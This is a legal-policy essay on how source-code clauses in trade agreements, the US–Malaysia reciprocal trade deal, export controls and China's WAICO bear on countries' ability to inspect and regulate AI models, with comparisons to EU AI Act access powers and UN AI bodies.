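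*How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) compares two different source-code clauses that India has agreed to. In the India–UK agreement, a footnote to Article 12.15 recognises "algorithmic accountability" and lets authorities require companies to preserve code and make it available for investigations and inspections. Another footnote protects algorithms only if they are embedded in source code. A regulator could therefore ask a bank's supplier to explain in writing how its system ranks loan applicants.

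Neither footnote appears in the India–EU text released in February 2026. Article 9.9 of that text permits access for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement and court proceedings if the request serves a legitimate policy objective. It separately permits access for competition cases. Kushe argues that these exceptions help only once a case is under way. That reading seems too strict, since officials often carry out inspections before anything has gone wrong. However, the text gives India no clear right to audit high-risk systems routinely.

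Kushe also sees an imbalance, because the EU can examine AI systems under the AI Act while the agreement constrains India. If Article 9.9 binds both sides, as such clauses usually do, the EU could not use the AI Act as a defence against an Indian complaint. The imbalance is practical, because the EU already has a law that gives regulators access to AI systems and India has no comparable law.

Malaysia's exception for regulators repeats the USMCA's wording almost exactly. It covers only source code and algorithms, while the prohibition covers every kind of proprietary knowledge. The exception therefore lets Malaysia demand a model's code for a specific inspection, but not its weights. Separate exceptions cover government procurement, financial supervision and access to software used for critical infrastructure.

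| Clause | Algorithms | Model weights | Routine checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Protected when written as code | Probably not protected | Allowed if they meet an exception, including in certification |
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Expressly protected when written as code | Probably not protected | Doubtful; the exception is for specific cases |
| India–UK, Article 12.15 | Protected in code, but not in other forms | Probably not protected | Doubtful; access is for investigations and inspections |
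| India–EU, Article 9.9 | Protected in code; other forms disputed | Probably not protected | Doubtful; no express right to routine audits |
| US–Malaysia, Article 3.4 | Protected | Almost certainly protected | Doubtful for code; no general exception for weights |

### What EU regulators can demand

The AI Act gives regulators two main ways to get source code. The first is for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Under *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, the national authorities that supervise products on the market get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, where this is relevant and necessary for their tasks. They can see the source code only after a reasoned request. The code must be necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's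 data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

The July 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office the same powers over certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, the Office can ask for code by a simple request, which the company may refuse, or by a formal decision backed by fines. The Office can also order companies to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance.

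The second route covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has already requested is not enough. The Commission can then request access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code", but must state its reasons and a deadline.

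The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, among other things. The Commission can also demand the same access as the company's own employees and require the company to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. The regulation lists code and weights separately, which suggests that the Commission does not regard weights as a kind of source code.

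The March draft already contained most of this. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners objected that employee-level access would vary from company to company, and wanted access limited to what was "necessary and proportionate" to the evaluation. The final rules kept employee-level access but require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". They also lengthened the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

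These powers are fairly easy to defend under a source-code clause. The Commission acts on one model at a time, gives reasons, and binds its outside experts to confidentiality, which would make an evaluation look like a specific investigation even under the USMCA's wording. Article 207 also protects only software owned by British persons or companies. The EU has no such clause with the United States, so it has no such obligation to the United States for the code of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Google DeepMind is based in London, but whether Article 207 protects its code would depend on which Google company owns the code.

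### How trade officials changed the draft AI Act

The clause can affect a law without any dispute over it. In June 2022 Irion asked the Commission's trade department for its legal assessments of source-code clauses, AI and algorithms, in a request published as *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*. The department released some documents. The news outlet Euractiv then reported on papers Irion had obtained, which show how trade officials intervened in the drafting of the AI Act.

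According to a report quoted in Most Favoured Nation's trade newsletter, *Digital Trade Rulez*, the European Commission's trade department sent a note to the digital policy department on 9 April 2021 about the draft AI Act. It thanked the department for changing the requirements on technical documentation and asked for more changes to bring the source-code rules into line with the EU–UK agreement. The draft gave "full" access to the code to market surveillance authorities and the independent bodies that certify high-risk systems. Trade officials wanted to remove "full", limit access to checking compliance with the Act, and require anyone who saw the code to keep it confidential. The Commission made all the requested changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

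The strongest evidence that a source-code clause has affected AI regulation is that the officials changed a draft law because they thought the agreement might require it. Britain had not complained, and no tribunal had interpreted Article 207. The change also went further than the agreement, since the Act applies the same access rules to every provider, including American companies that Article 207 does not protect.

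The documents do not show that the clause stopped regulators from doing their work. Authorities can still obtain code when they need it to check compliance, so Auffret's claim that the change made it very complicated for them to protect citizens goes too far. Regulators would probably have accepted a duty of confidentiality anyway. The requirement to try other methods first came later in the legislative process and was not among the changes Euractiv described. Article 207 also did not prevent the EU from giving the Commission much broader access to frontier models in 2026.

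In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked for the European Commission trade department's papers on the AI Act. The Commission withheld some of them because publication could weaken its position in trade negotiations, including the WTO talks on electronic commerce. It released more in September 2024, during the inquiry that ended with the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give full public access*. By then the AI Act was law, so these papers came too late to help anyone challenge the department's advice while legislators were debating the text.

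### Whether the exceptions are enough

*AI Regulation in the European Union and Trade Law* (Irion, 2021), a study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, argued that the source-code clause restricts the EU's right to regulate AI. On this view, a law that requires outside audits of source code breaches the clause by default and can stand only if the government justifies it under an exception. Trade agreements are also hard to change, so a clause written for ordinary software may still bind regulators when a new kind of AI needs a new kind of audit.

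Irion also argues that the clause covers audits that study only a system's inputs and outputs, because the interfaces through which auditors send questions are themselves made of source code. This part of the argument is weaker. An auditor who sends questions to a model sees only its answers, and a rule that requires a company to open an interface does not ordinarily require it to reveal the interface's source code.

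Defenders of the clause can reply that its exceptions already give regulators the access they need. In the EU–UK agreement, both sides reaffirm their right to regulate for public safety and consumer protection, and regulators can use the exceptions for certification, security and online safety. The AI Act supports this reply, since the EU adopted the Act's access powers when the agreement's source-code clause, Article 207, was already in place.

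The reply is convincing for Article 207 but much less so for the others. The USMCA's exception depends on the word "specific", and Malaysia's omits weights. Even the EU–UK right to regulate adds less than it seems to because, according to Irion and Burri, a government normally has to exercise it through the general exceptions, which require the regulator to show that no less restrictive method would work. A cautious legal department may advise against a rule that a tribunal would have upheld, which is roughly what Irion fears.

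It is also too early to know how much access regulators will need to audit complex AI systems, as *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024) points out. The paper warns against settling on trade rules that could prevent effective audits. EDRi (2025), a European digital rights network, similarly thinks the EU's digital trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea could constrain how EU digital laws develop.

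Irion's study suggested that the EU could drop the clause, since copyright and trade secret law already protect source code. Its alternative was to narrow the clause, either by limiting it to forced technology transfer or by exempting measures on algorithmic accountability. Narrowing it is the better option, because the clause would still protect a company from a government that wanted its code for a local competitor. The India–UK footnote is a cautious step in that direction.

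### A demand to inspect every frontier model

A country might ban the release of any frontier model until a regulator has received its source code and weights for inspection. Whether the ban is allowed depends on which trade agreement the country has joined and on whether another treaty requires the inspection.

If Britain had a law of this kind and a French developer wanted to release a model in London, Britain could probably demand the weights, because Article 207 does not protect them. A demand for the source code would be harder to justify. The EU could argue that the regulator should test the model first and ask for code only if the tests leave doubts, as the EU's own authorities must do with high-risk systems. This argument is strong under the general exceptions, which require the least trade-restrictive method. Britain would do better to rely on the online safety exception, whose text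 has no such requirement, or on the security exceptions if the model could help somebody build a weapon.

So far there is no conflict between treaties. If none of the exceptions in its trade agreement applied, Britain would have passed a law that breaches the agreement. But suppose the EU and the UK join a safety treaty in 2030 that requires them to inspect the code and weights of every frontier model before release. An interpreter would first try to reconcile the two treaties, and the new one would be good evidence that both sides consider the inspections necessary. The exceptions would then probably apply, and the treaties would not conflict under either definition.

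If a tribunal decided that no exception applied, the treaties would conflict even in the narrow sense, because the safety treaty would require Britain to demand the French developer's code and Article 207 would forbid it. Under the later-in-time rule, the safety treaty would prevail, provided the tribunal accepted that the two treaties share a subject matter. It would probably prevail under the special-law rule too, because it concerns the code of a few very capable models, while Article 207 concerns the code of all software. If the two sides signed a new digital trade agreement in 2032 with the same clause and no exceptions, the trade clause would prevail under the later-in-time rule, but the safety treaty would probably still prevail under the special-law rule.

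A safety treaty that only permitted inspections of AI models would protect those inspections less well than one that required them. Under the narrow definition of conflict, which covers only obligations that a state cannot meet at the same time, the trade clause would prevail by default, because the state could comply with both treaties by not inspecting. Under the wide definition, which also covers cases where one treaty permits what another prohibits, a tribunal could apply the same rules of priority as it would to two incompatible obligations.

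Malaysia would have a harder time making the same demand of an American developer under its 2025 agreement with the United States, which takes effect only once both governments have completed their legal procedures. Malaysia could argue that each check before release is a specific inspection, in which case the agreement might allow it to demand the code. It has no such argument for the weights, and a national law that required developers to provide them would breach Article 3.4.

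If Malaysia and the United States had both joined the 2030 safety treaty, its duty to inspect weights would conflict with Article 3.4 in the narrow sense. The safety treaty would probably prevail because it is later and more specific. If only Malaysia had joined, it would owe the other parties an inspection that it had promised the United States not to require, and neither priority rule would remove that conflict.

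Malaysia could ask the United States to consent to the inspections, or ask its safety partners to accept tests through an interface. It could also lawfully end the trade agreement with 180 days' notice. If it inspected the weights while the agreement was in force, the United States could respond with tariffs, which may matter more to Malaysia than which treaty prevails legally.

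## The United States' reciprocal trade agreements and their partners' other commitments

Malaysia's agreement with the United States also affects what Malaysia can promise other countries. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Trump had announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods that April. Under the agreement, the United States charges 19% on most of them and no reciprocal tariff on a list of others. In return, Malaysia opens its markets and follows parts of American trade and security policy. The main text never mentions AI, but several of its clauses could affect a later agreement on AI safety.

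### What Malaysia promised about other countries

Under Article 3.3, Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The agreement does not define those interests or specify who decides whether a new agreement jeopardises them. The United States has no matching duty to consult Malaysia.

Under Article 5.3(3), if Malaysia concludes a new bilateral free trade agreement or "preferential" economic agreement that jeopardises essential US interests, and consultations fail, the United States may end its trade agreement with Malaysia and restore the April 2025 tariff. A digital agreement without trade preferences might fall under Article 3.3 but not Article 5.3(3). Falling outside Article 5.3(3) would give Malaysia little protection, because either side can end the US-Malaysia agreement for any reason.

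The United States has used a similar clause before. Under the USMCA, if one member concludes a free trade agreement with a "non-market" country, the other members may leave on six months' notice.

Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timeline for adopting one. The clause covers services as well as goods, so the United States could ask Malaysia to match a ban on Chinese AI services. Malaysia could respond that the clause addresses a "shared" concern and that Malaysia does not share this one. That is a fair reading, though "shared" might only describe the clause's purpose, not set a condition.

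Under Article 5.2, Malaysia is to use its own regulatory process to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" the controls, for example by selling China what American companies cannot. The controls "in force" presumably include future ones, so Malaysia would be agreeing to follow rules it has no part in writing. In return, the United States may take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls. This matters to Malaysia because its data centres need American chips.

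In Article 7.1, both governments "recognize" their rights and obligations under the WTO agreements. This wording is weaker than a clause making the agreement subject to WTO law, which would give WTO law priority. It would still help Malaysia argue that Articles 5.1 and 5.2 should be read consistently with its WTO commitments to China. But Article 7.1 also specifically mentions the WTO provisions on essential security, which the United States would cite to defend its restrictions.

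### Alignment or loss of sovereignty

The Office of the US Trade Representative's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* presents these clauses as "economic security alignment". The two countries are to act together against other countries' unfair trade policies, cooperate on export controls and stop companies from evading duties. There is a reasonable case for this, because American tariffs and controls would be much less effective if Chinese companies could route goods or chips through Malaysia. Malaysia also had its own reasons to act on chips, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips.

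Critics object that nearly all the duties fall on one side. Even Tengku Zafrul, trade minister when the deal was signed, acknowledged before leaving office that it was lopsided, according to Stock's *Malaysia and the United States*. His successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament in January 2026 that the two governments had to redefine matters such as sovereignty and national interest before ratification, according to The Star's *ART trade deal still under review* (2026). The trade ministry had earlier maintained that Malaysia's sovereignty was fully safeguarded. In The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025), the ministry described the deal as a defence against unilateral tariffs, unlike a conventional free trade agreement.

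Malaysia's trade minister has answered critics of Article 3.3 by pointing out that it only requires consultation. The Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957 supports this answer. Spain had objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake whose outflow ran into Spain. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but did not need its consent. The minister's answer does not apply to Articles 5.1 and 5.2, which require Malaysia to act.

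### The other nine agreements

The United States had concluded ten agreements of this type by August 2026, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), a guide from CCIA, an American technology industry association. The other partners are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Taiwan. All ten agreements forbid discrimination against American digital services, and CCIA suggests that the digital clauses could become a template for later negotiations. CCIA treats the American deals with the EU, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom as frameworks for further talks.

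Bangladesh accepted a harsher penalty than Malaysia. If Bangladesh breaks any provision and consultations fail, the United States may restore the April 2025 tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods. Malaysia's agreement mentions that penalty only in connection with rival trade agreements. For other breaches, that agreement lets either side "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law". Indonesia's agreement adds a right to request consultations if imports surge or the bilateral trade deficit grows.

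None of the ten enforcement clauses sends disputes to a court or arbitrators. The United States can decide for itself whether a partner has complied and then raise tariffs under its own law. A partner can do the same, but Bangladesh, for example, has much less leverage over the United States than the United States has over it.

### Tariffs without ratification

Malaysia's agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that their legal procedures are complete, unless they agree on another date. On 20 February 2026, before the agreement had taken effect, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the April 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. In March, Johari said the agreement no longer applied, according to The Star's *ART deal not applicable after US Supreme Court overturns tariffs, says Johari* (2026).

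Stock concluded that Malaysia had formally left the agreement, but the government's later statements contradict this. In July, Johari said the government would carry out assessments and talk to members of parliament before deciding on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). Opposition members have also challenged the agreement in court.

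The Supreme Court's ruling did not void the agreement, because a national court cannot cancel a treaty. But the ruling removed the tariff that Malaysia had signed the agreement to reduce, which gives Malaysia a good reason not to ratify it.

For now Malaysia has only a signatory's duty not to defeat the agreement's object and purpose. It does not have to consult Washington, match US import restrictions or follow US export controls. Johari's remark in March might have ended that duty if it amounted to a refusal to join, but his later statements suggest that Malaysia has not decided.

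The United States has found another legal basis for tariffs in Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which permits them against unfair trade practices after an investigation. Xinhua's *Malaysia to continue engagement with US over forced labor tariffs, says PM* (2026) reports that the United States has imposed a 10% tariff on Malaysia over forced labour since 24 July 2026, compared with up to 12.5% for other economies. Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, notes that the lower rate depends on labour reforms that Malaysia has promised.

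In November USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including Malaysia, burdened American commerce. It proposed a tariff of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the rate could rise to 25% if the United States is dissatisfied with consultations and with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. USTR is to set the final rate in early 2027. Malaysiakini describes these rates as net of existing Section 301 duties, but Johari has warned that the total could reach 28% if the 18% is added to the current 10% (The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026)).

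Johari argues that the total US tariff cannot exceed the agreed 19%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026). This is a fair political argument but a weak legal one, because the agreement is not in force, and even if it were, Article 7.4 would let the United States add tariffs against unfair trade practices.

The United States can use tariffs to make Malaysia carry out promises that do not yet bind it. It is applying similar pressure to countries that have not reached an agreement. China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) lists proposed rates for Vietnam of 20% with an agreement and up to 35% without one, and for India of 17% with an agreement and up to 25% without one. Yet Thailand, which is not among CCIA's ten partners, faces the same 18% rate as Malaysia, so Malaysia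 seems to have gained little by signing early.

### A digital agreement that requires AI testing

If the EU offered Malaysia a digital trade agreement that required both sides to test frontier models for safety before release, Malaysia could sign it today without telling the United States. Malaysia's duty to consult the United States is not in force, and safety tests would not defeat the purpose of the US agreement, which is about tariffs and market access.

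If the American agreement were in force, Malaysia would have to consult the United States before signing, unless it was confident that the tests threatened no essential US interest. After consulting in good faith, it could sign even if the United States objected. The duties to consult and to test would not conflict under either definition, since Malaysia could carry out both.

The United States might still object to the tests themselves. Article 3.2 forbids measures that discriminate against American digital services, though a footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest. A test for every frontier model formally treats all developers alike, but it would mostly affect American and Chinese companies, because few others build such models. Malaysia could respond that the article on digital taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", while Article 3.2 lacks those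 words. Article 3.2 therefore probably does not prohibit every rule that happens to affect American companies most.

AI in physical products could bring Malaysia's agreements with the United States and the EU into conflict. Under Article 2.2, Malaysia must admit American goods that meet American or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". If the EU agreement also required safety tests of AI in medical scanners, Malaysia would have to impose tests on American scanners that it had promised the United States not to impose. The two duties would conflict even in the narrow sense, and no priority rule settles a conflict between promises to different partners. Malaysia would have to breach one agreement unless the EU exempted American scanners or accepted American tests as equivalent.

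Recognising European tests could also weaken the safety baseline. Under Article 2.7, any commitment on trade in services that Malaysia makes to another country in a trade agreement automatically extends to the United States, unless it is made within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. If Malaysia agreed to admit any model that a European evaluator had approved, the United States could argue that Malaysia must also admit models approved by American evaluators. If the American tests were easier, developers could use them to avoid the European standard.

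The legal position would be the same if China offered the agreement, but the United States would be much more likely to see a threat to its essential interests.

The tariff threat gives the United States more influence than Article 3.3 does. According to Stock, the United States took 13% of Malaysia's exports in 2024, and a government with that much at stake may drop a testing clause it is entitled to sign. The specific threat in Article 5.3(3) has weakened because the Supreme Court rejected the legal basis for the tariffs it refers to. The United States could use Section 301 instead, but it would have to investigate first.

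Malaysia would run less risk by joining a multilateral treaty on AI safety. Article 5.3(3) applies only to bilateral agreements, and a treaty about testing with no trade rules would not be a digital trade agreement under Article 3.3.

### American and Chinese export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own AI export controls, which would restrict 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. They would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not access to those models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese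 AI* (2026) explains.

The American and Chinese export controls are national laws, so the Vienna Convention does not rank them against each other. Article 5.2 of Malaysia's agreement with the United States would require Malaysia to follow the American controls once the agreement was in force. Malaysia has no comparable duty to enforce China's controls, which mainly apply to Chinese exporters and to customers who accept their licence terms.

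A company can usually obey both governments. For example, a Malaysian data centre might have to keep its American chips out of China and obtain a Chinese licence before hosting a restricted Chinese model. These rules could reduce its business, but they do not conflict.

A conflict arises if one government demands what the other forbids. The United States might insist on inspecting the models that run on chips it supplies to a data centre, while a Chinese model's licence might forbid the data centre to show the model to anyone. The data centre would then have to give up either the chips or the model. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law creates a similar problem, because it forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies and lets those companies sue. A Malaysian supplier that dropped a Chinese customer to comply with American controls could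 lose a case in a Chinese court, and the judgment could be enforced against any assets it had in China.

Malaysia could also face a conflict between treaties. If matching American controls meant breaking WTO rules on export restrictions, China would keep its WTO rights, and Malaysia would have to rely on the WTO's security exceptions.

Malaysia faces pressure from China as well as from the US tariff threat, because it trades more with China than with the United States. In practice, the United States and China will probably each prevail over the technology they supply, because Washington can stop shipments of American chips and Beijing can refuse to license a Chinese model.

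A Malaysian safety regulator would therefore have limited access to the best Chinese and American models. It would probably need China's permission to inspect a restricted Chinese model's weights, and Article 3.4 would stop it from demanding an American company's weights. It could still test the models through an interface, which the Chinese draft does not rule out, and could examine open-source models in full.

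### Treaties made to conflict with other treaties

Surabhi Ranganathan's *Strategically Created Treaty Conflicts and the Politics of International Law* (2014) examines treaty conflicts that governments create on purpose. Lawyers often discuss such conflicts as accidents that result from many governments negotiating many agreements. In the cases Ranganathan describes, a state that dislikes a multilateral regime and cannot change it from within concludes a treaty with other states, knowing that the treaty is incompatible with the regime. The new treaty is normally still valid, and the conflict puts pressure on everyone else to change the original rules.

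One of Ranganathan's cases is the American campaign against the International Criminal Court. The Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, obliges its parties to surrender suspects. The United States had signed the statute but announced in 2002 that it would not join. It then asked governments one by one to promise not to surrender Americans to the Court without US consent, and about a hundred agreed.

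American officials relied on Article 98(2) of the statute, which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would break certain international agreements. The EU replied that the article did not cover the American agreement as drafted, and that members of the Court would violate the statute by signing it. Congress backed the campaign by cutting military aid to many members that refused to sign.

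As in this campaign, the United States is negotiating the reciprocal trade agreements separately with much weaker partners and penalising those that hold out. Article 7.1 also serves a similar purpose to Article 98(2), since the United States can cite an exception in the existing regime to defend an agreement that works against it. Ranganathan's account therefore fits the trade agreements quite well. Articles 5.1 and 5.2 could push partners to treat China worse than WTO rules normally allow. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained in November that declarations at the WTO and elsewhere had not produced meaningful change.

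This account fits AI safety poorly. No existing treaty obliges Malaysia to test frontier models, so the United States had none to undermine when it drafted Article 3.3. The clause gives the United States a chance to influence Malaysia's future agreements before Malaysia signs them. Nothing in the agreement's main text suggests that its drafters were thinking about AI tests. The account would fit better if governments concluded a testing treaty and the United States then used new trade agreements to keep its partners from carrying it out.

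The campaign against the Court also had drawbacks for the United States. American commanders complained that the aid cuts were losing them influence in Latin America, and Washington began lifting the cuts in 2006. Tariffs may last longer than the aid cuts did, because they raise revenue for the government that imposes them.

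## China's World AI Cooperation Organization beside the United Nations bodies

The campaign against the International Criminal Court relied on agreements that contradicted an existing treaty. A government can also challenge existing institutions by founding a rival, even if its members never face contradictory duties. China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and much of its work overlaps with that of two new United Nations bodies, a dialogue among governments and a scientific panel.

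### A founding treaty awaiting ratifications

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed two weeks later, according to Chinese state television (央视新闻, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). The United States has not joined. *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (Silva, 2026) describes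 Brazil's membership as a hedge between China and the United States.

Unlike the summit declarations, the founding agreement is clearly meant to be a treaty. It creates an intergovernmental organisation, sets rules on its structure, decisions and membership, and requires governments to complete their own legal procedures. China's legislature approved ratification in early November, before any other country had ratified. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman then said that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would keep working to make it operational, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

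A treaty with 38 signatories would rarely enter into force after only two acceptances, and neither government has announced that this one has. For now, the signatories probably have only the duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

### What WAICO is supposed to do

WAICO's stated aim is to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction, but its planned work is mostly about development. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the priority as helping developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects, and support the UN's work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), published by a regional body for communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards.

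Brazil's foreign ministry says WAICO stands for safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to Farinelli (2026), in *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*. But none of the published descriptions mentions a duty to test a model, report an accident or hold back a dangerous release. 孙 and 周 report that membership will not place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development. This wording allows necessary restrictions, so members could still agree on safety rules later, though the descriptions so far give little reason to expect strict ones.

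The conference that followed the signing produced a separate plan on ethical governance, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists among its outcome documents. Such action plans are normally non-binding.

### The UN dialogue and scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created both of its bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which limits them to non-military AI. The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They are to write an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarising the research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They can tell governments how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, but they can't recommend a ban.

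The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss such findings and compare their policies. Its two chairs then write a non-binding summary.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel was due to present its first report at the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva in July, shortly before the signing ceremony in Shanghai. Both UN bodies are working, while WAICO is still being set up.

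| | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty, apparently not yet in force | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly resolution |
| Participants | 38 founding member states | All UN members, companies and civil society | 40 experts |
| Main work | Training, industrial cooperation, technical standards | Discussion of AI governance | Yearly summary of research |
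| States' duties on AI safety | None announced | None | None |

### A country that belongs to all of them

Georgia, a UN member, signed the Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 and WAICO's agreement in July 2026. If Georgia ratifies both treaties and both enter into force, the convention would oblige it to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights. WAICO would presumably expect it to attend meetings, cooperate and perhaps pay a contribution. The UN resolution would add no duty to act on the panel's findings. Georgia could do everything the two treaties require, so there is no conflict in the narrow sense.

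The assurance about "unnecessary" restrictions comes closest to a conflict in the wide sense, but an interpreter could easily treat the convention's safeguards as necessary. 孙 and 周 also report that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with others.

This could change if members gave WAICO the power to adopt binding rules. For example, a rule might require every member to admit any hiring system that another member has certified. If Chinese certifiers did not check for discrimination, Georgia might have to admit a system that the convention requires it to examine. Because China is not a party to the convention, Georgia would have made incompatible promises to different partners, as Malaysia might under its agreement with the United States.

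### Rival standards, money and experts

WAICO is more likely to compete with other bodies than to contradict them. It could compete over technical standards, such as a method for measuring a medical AI system's error rate. Standards are usually voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some of them legal weight. When governments write technical rules for goods, they must normally use relevant international standards as a basis, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. If WAICO published a lenient standard for AI in medical scanners and the International Organization for Standardization published a strict one, an exporter's government could cite the lenient one to challenge a country that demanded more.

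Not every standard qualifies as international under WTO rules. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the organisation behind a "dolphin-safe" label for tuna was not an international standardising body, because new countries could join only by invitation. WAICO's admission rules could therefore affect the legal weight of its standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) describes China's plans for membership open to any sovereign state. Even if WAICO's standards qualify, the WTO agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a scanner containing AI but probably not to an online chatbot.

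WAICO and the UN will also seek money for the same purpose. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries, a goal close to WAICO's priority. The General Assembly had asked him to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, and the UN is short of cash. China could finance a Shanghai headquarters largely by itself.

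Many governments lack AI experts more than they lack money. A ministry with three people who understand AI models cannot send them to every meeting in Geneva and Shanghai and also have them write national rules. It may well favour whichever body pays for travel and offers training.

Governments can also choose the body with the weakest requirements, which political scientists call forum shopping. A government under pressure to accept outside testing could cite its WAICO membership as proof that it supports "safe" AI. It is too early to accuse any government of this, and joining several bodies can also be ordinary caution. Indonesia, for instance, has both a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States and a seat in WAICO.

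Forum shopping is riskiest in countries that have no AI law and might adopt WAICO's standards as a complete set of rules.

### Overlapping bodies with nobody in charge

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject, with none ranked above the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. The later-in-time rule can produce an answer when two treaties between the same states conflict, but it doesn't help a government decide which of two compatible organisations deserves its money or its best scientists.

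In 2025, Geith and colleagues made the first systematic study of the AI regime complex, coding more than a hundred institutions. Guey and colleagues summarise the findings as no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour matters most here, because if many bodies already do similar work, another one with a broad mandate will probably duplicate some of it.

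Geith's team studied relations between institutions and finished before WAICO existed. Guey and colleagues, who work in Beijing and Rio de Janeiro, studied the institutions' priorities. They coded fifteen bodies and texts in June 2026, a month before the signing. Each could gain up to one point apiece for emphasising sovereignty, development and openness, and lose up to one point apiece for emphasising rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN bodies 0 and the EU AI Act −2. They conclude that no existing organisation has open membership, a development agenda and no test of political values, a combination WAICO would offer.

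That usefully describes WAICO's appeal, but the index measures safety poorly. Because safety counts against development, a body that cared a lot about both could score the same as one that cared about neither. The researchers also had to rely on China's plans for WAICO. They gave it one point out of five for its formal structure, and would presumably give it more now that it has a signed agreement with rules on decisions and membership.

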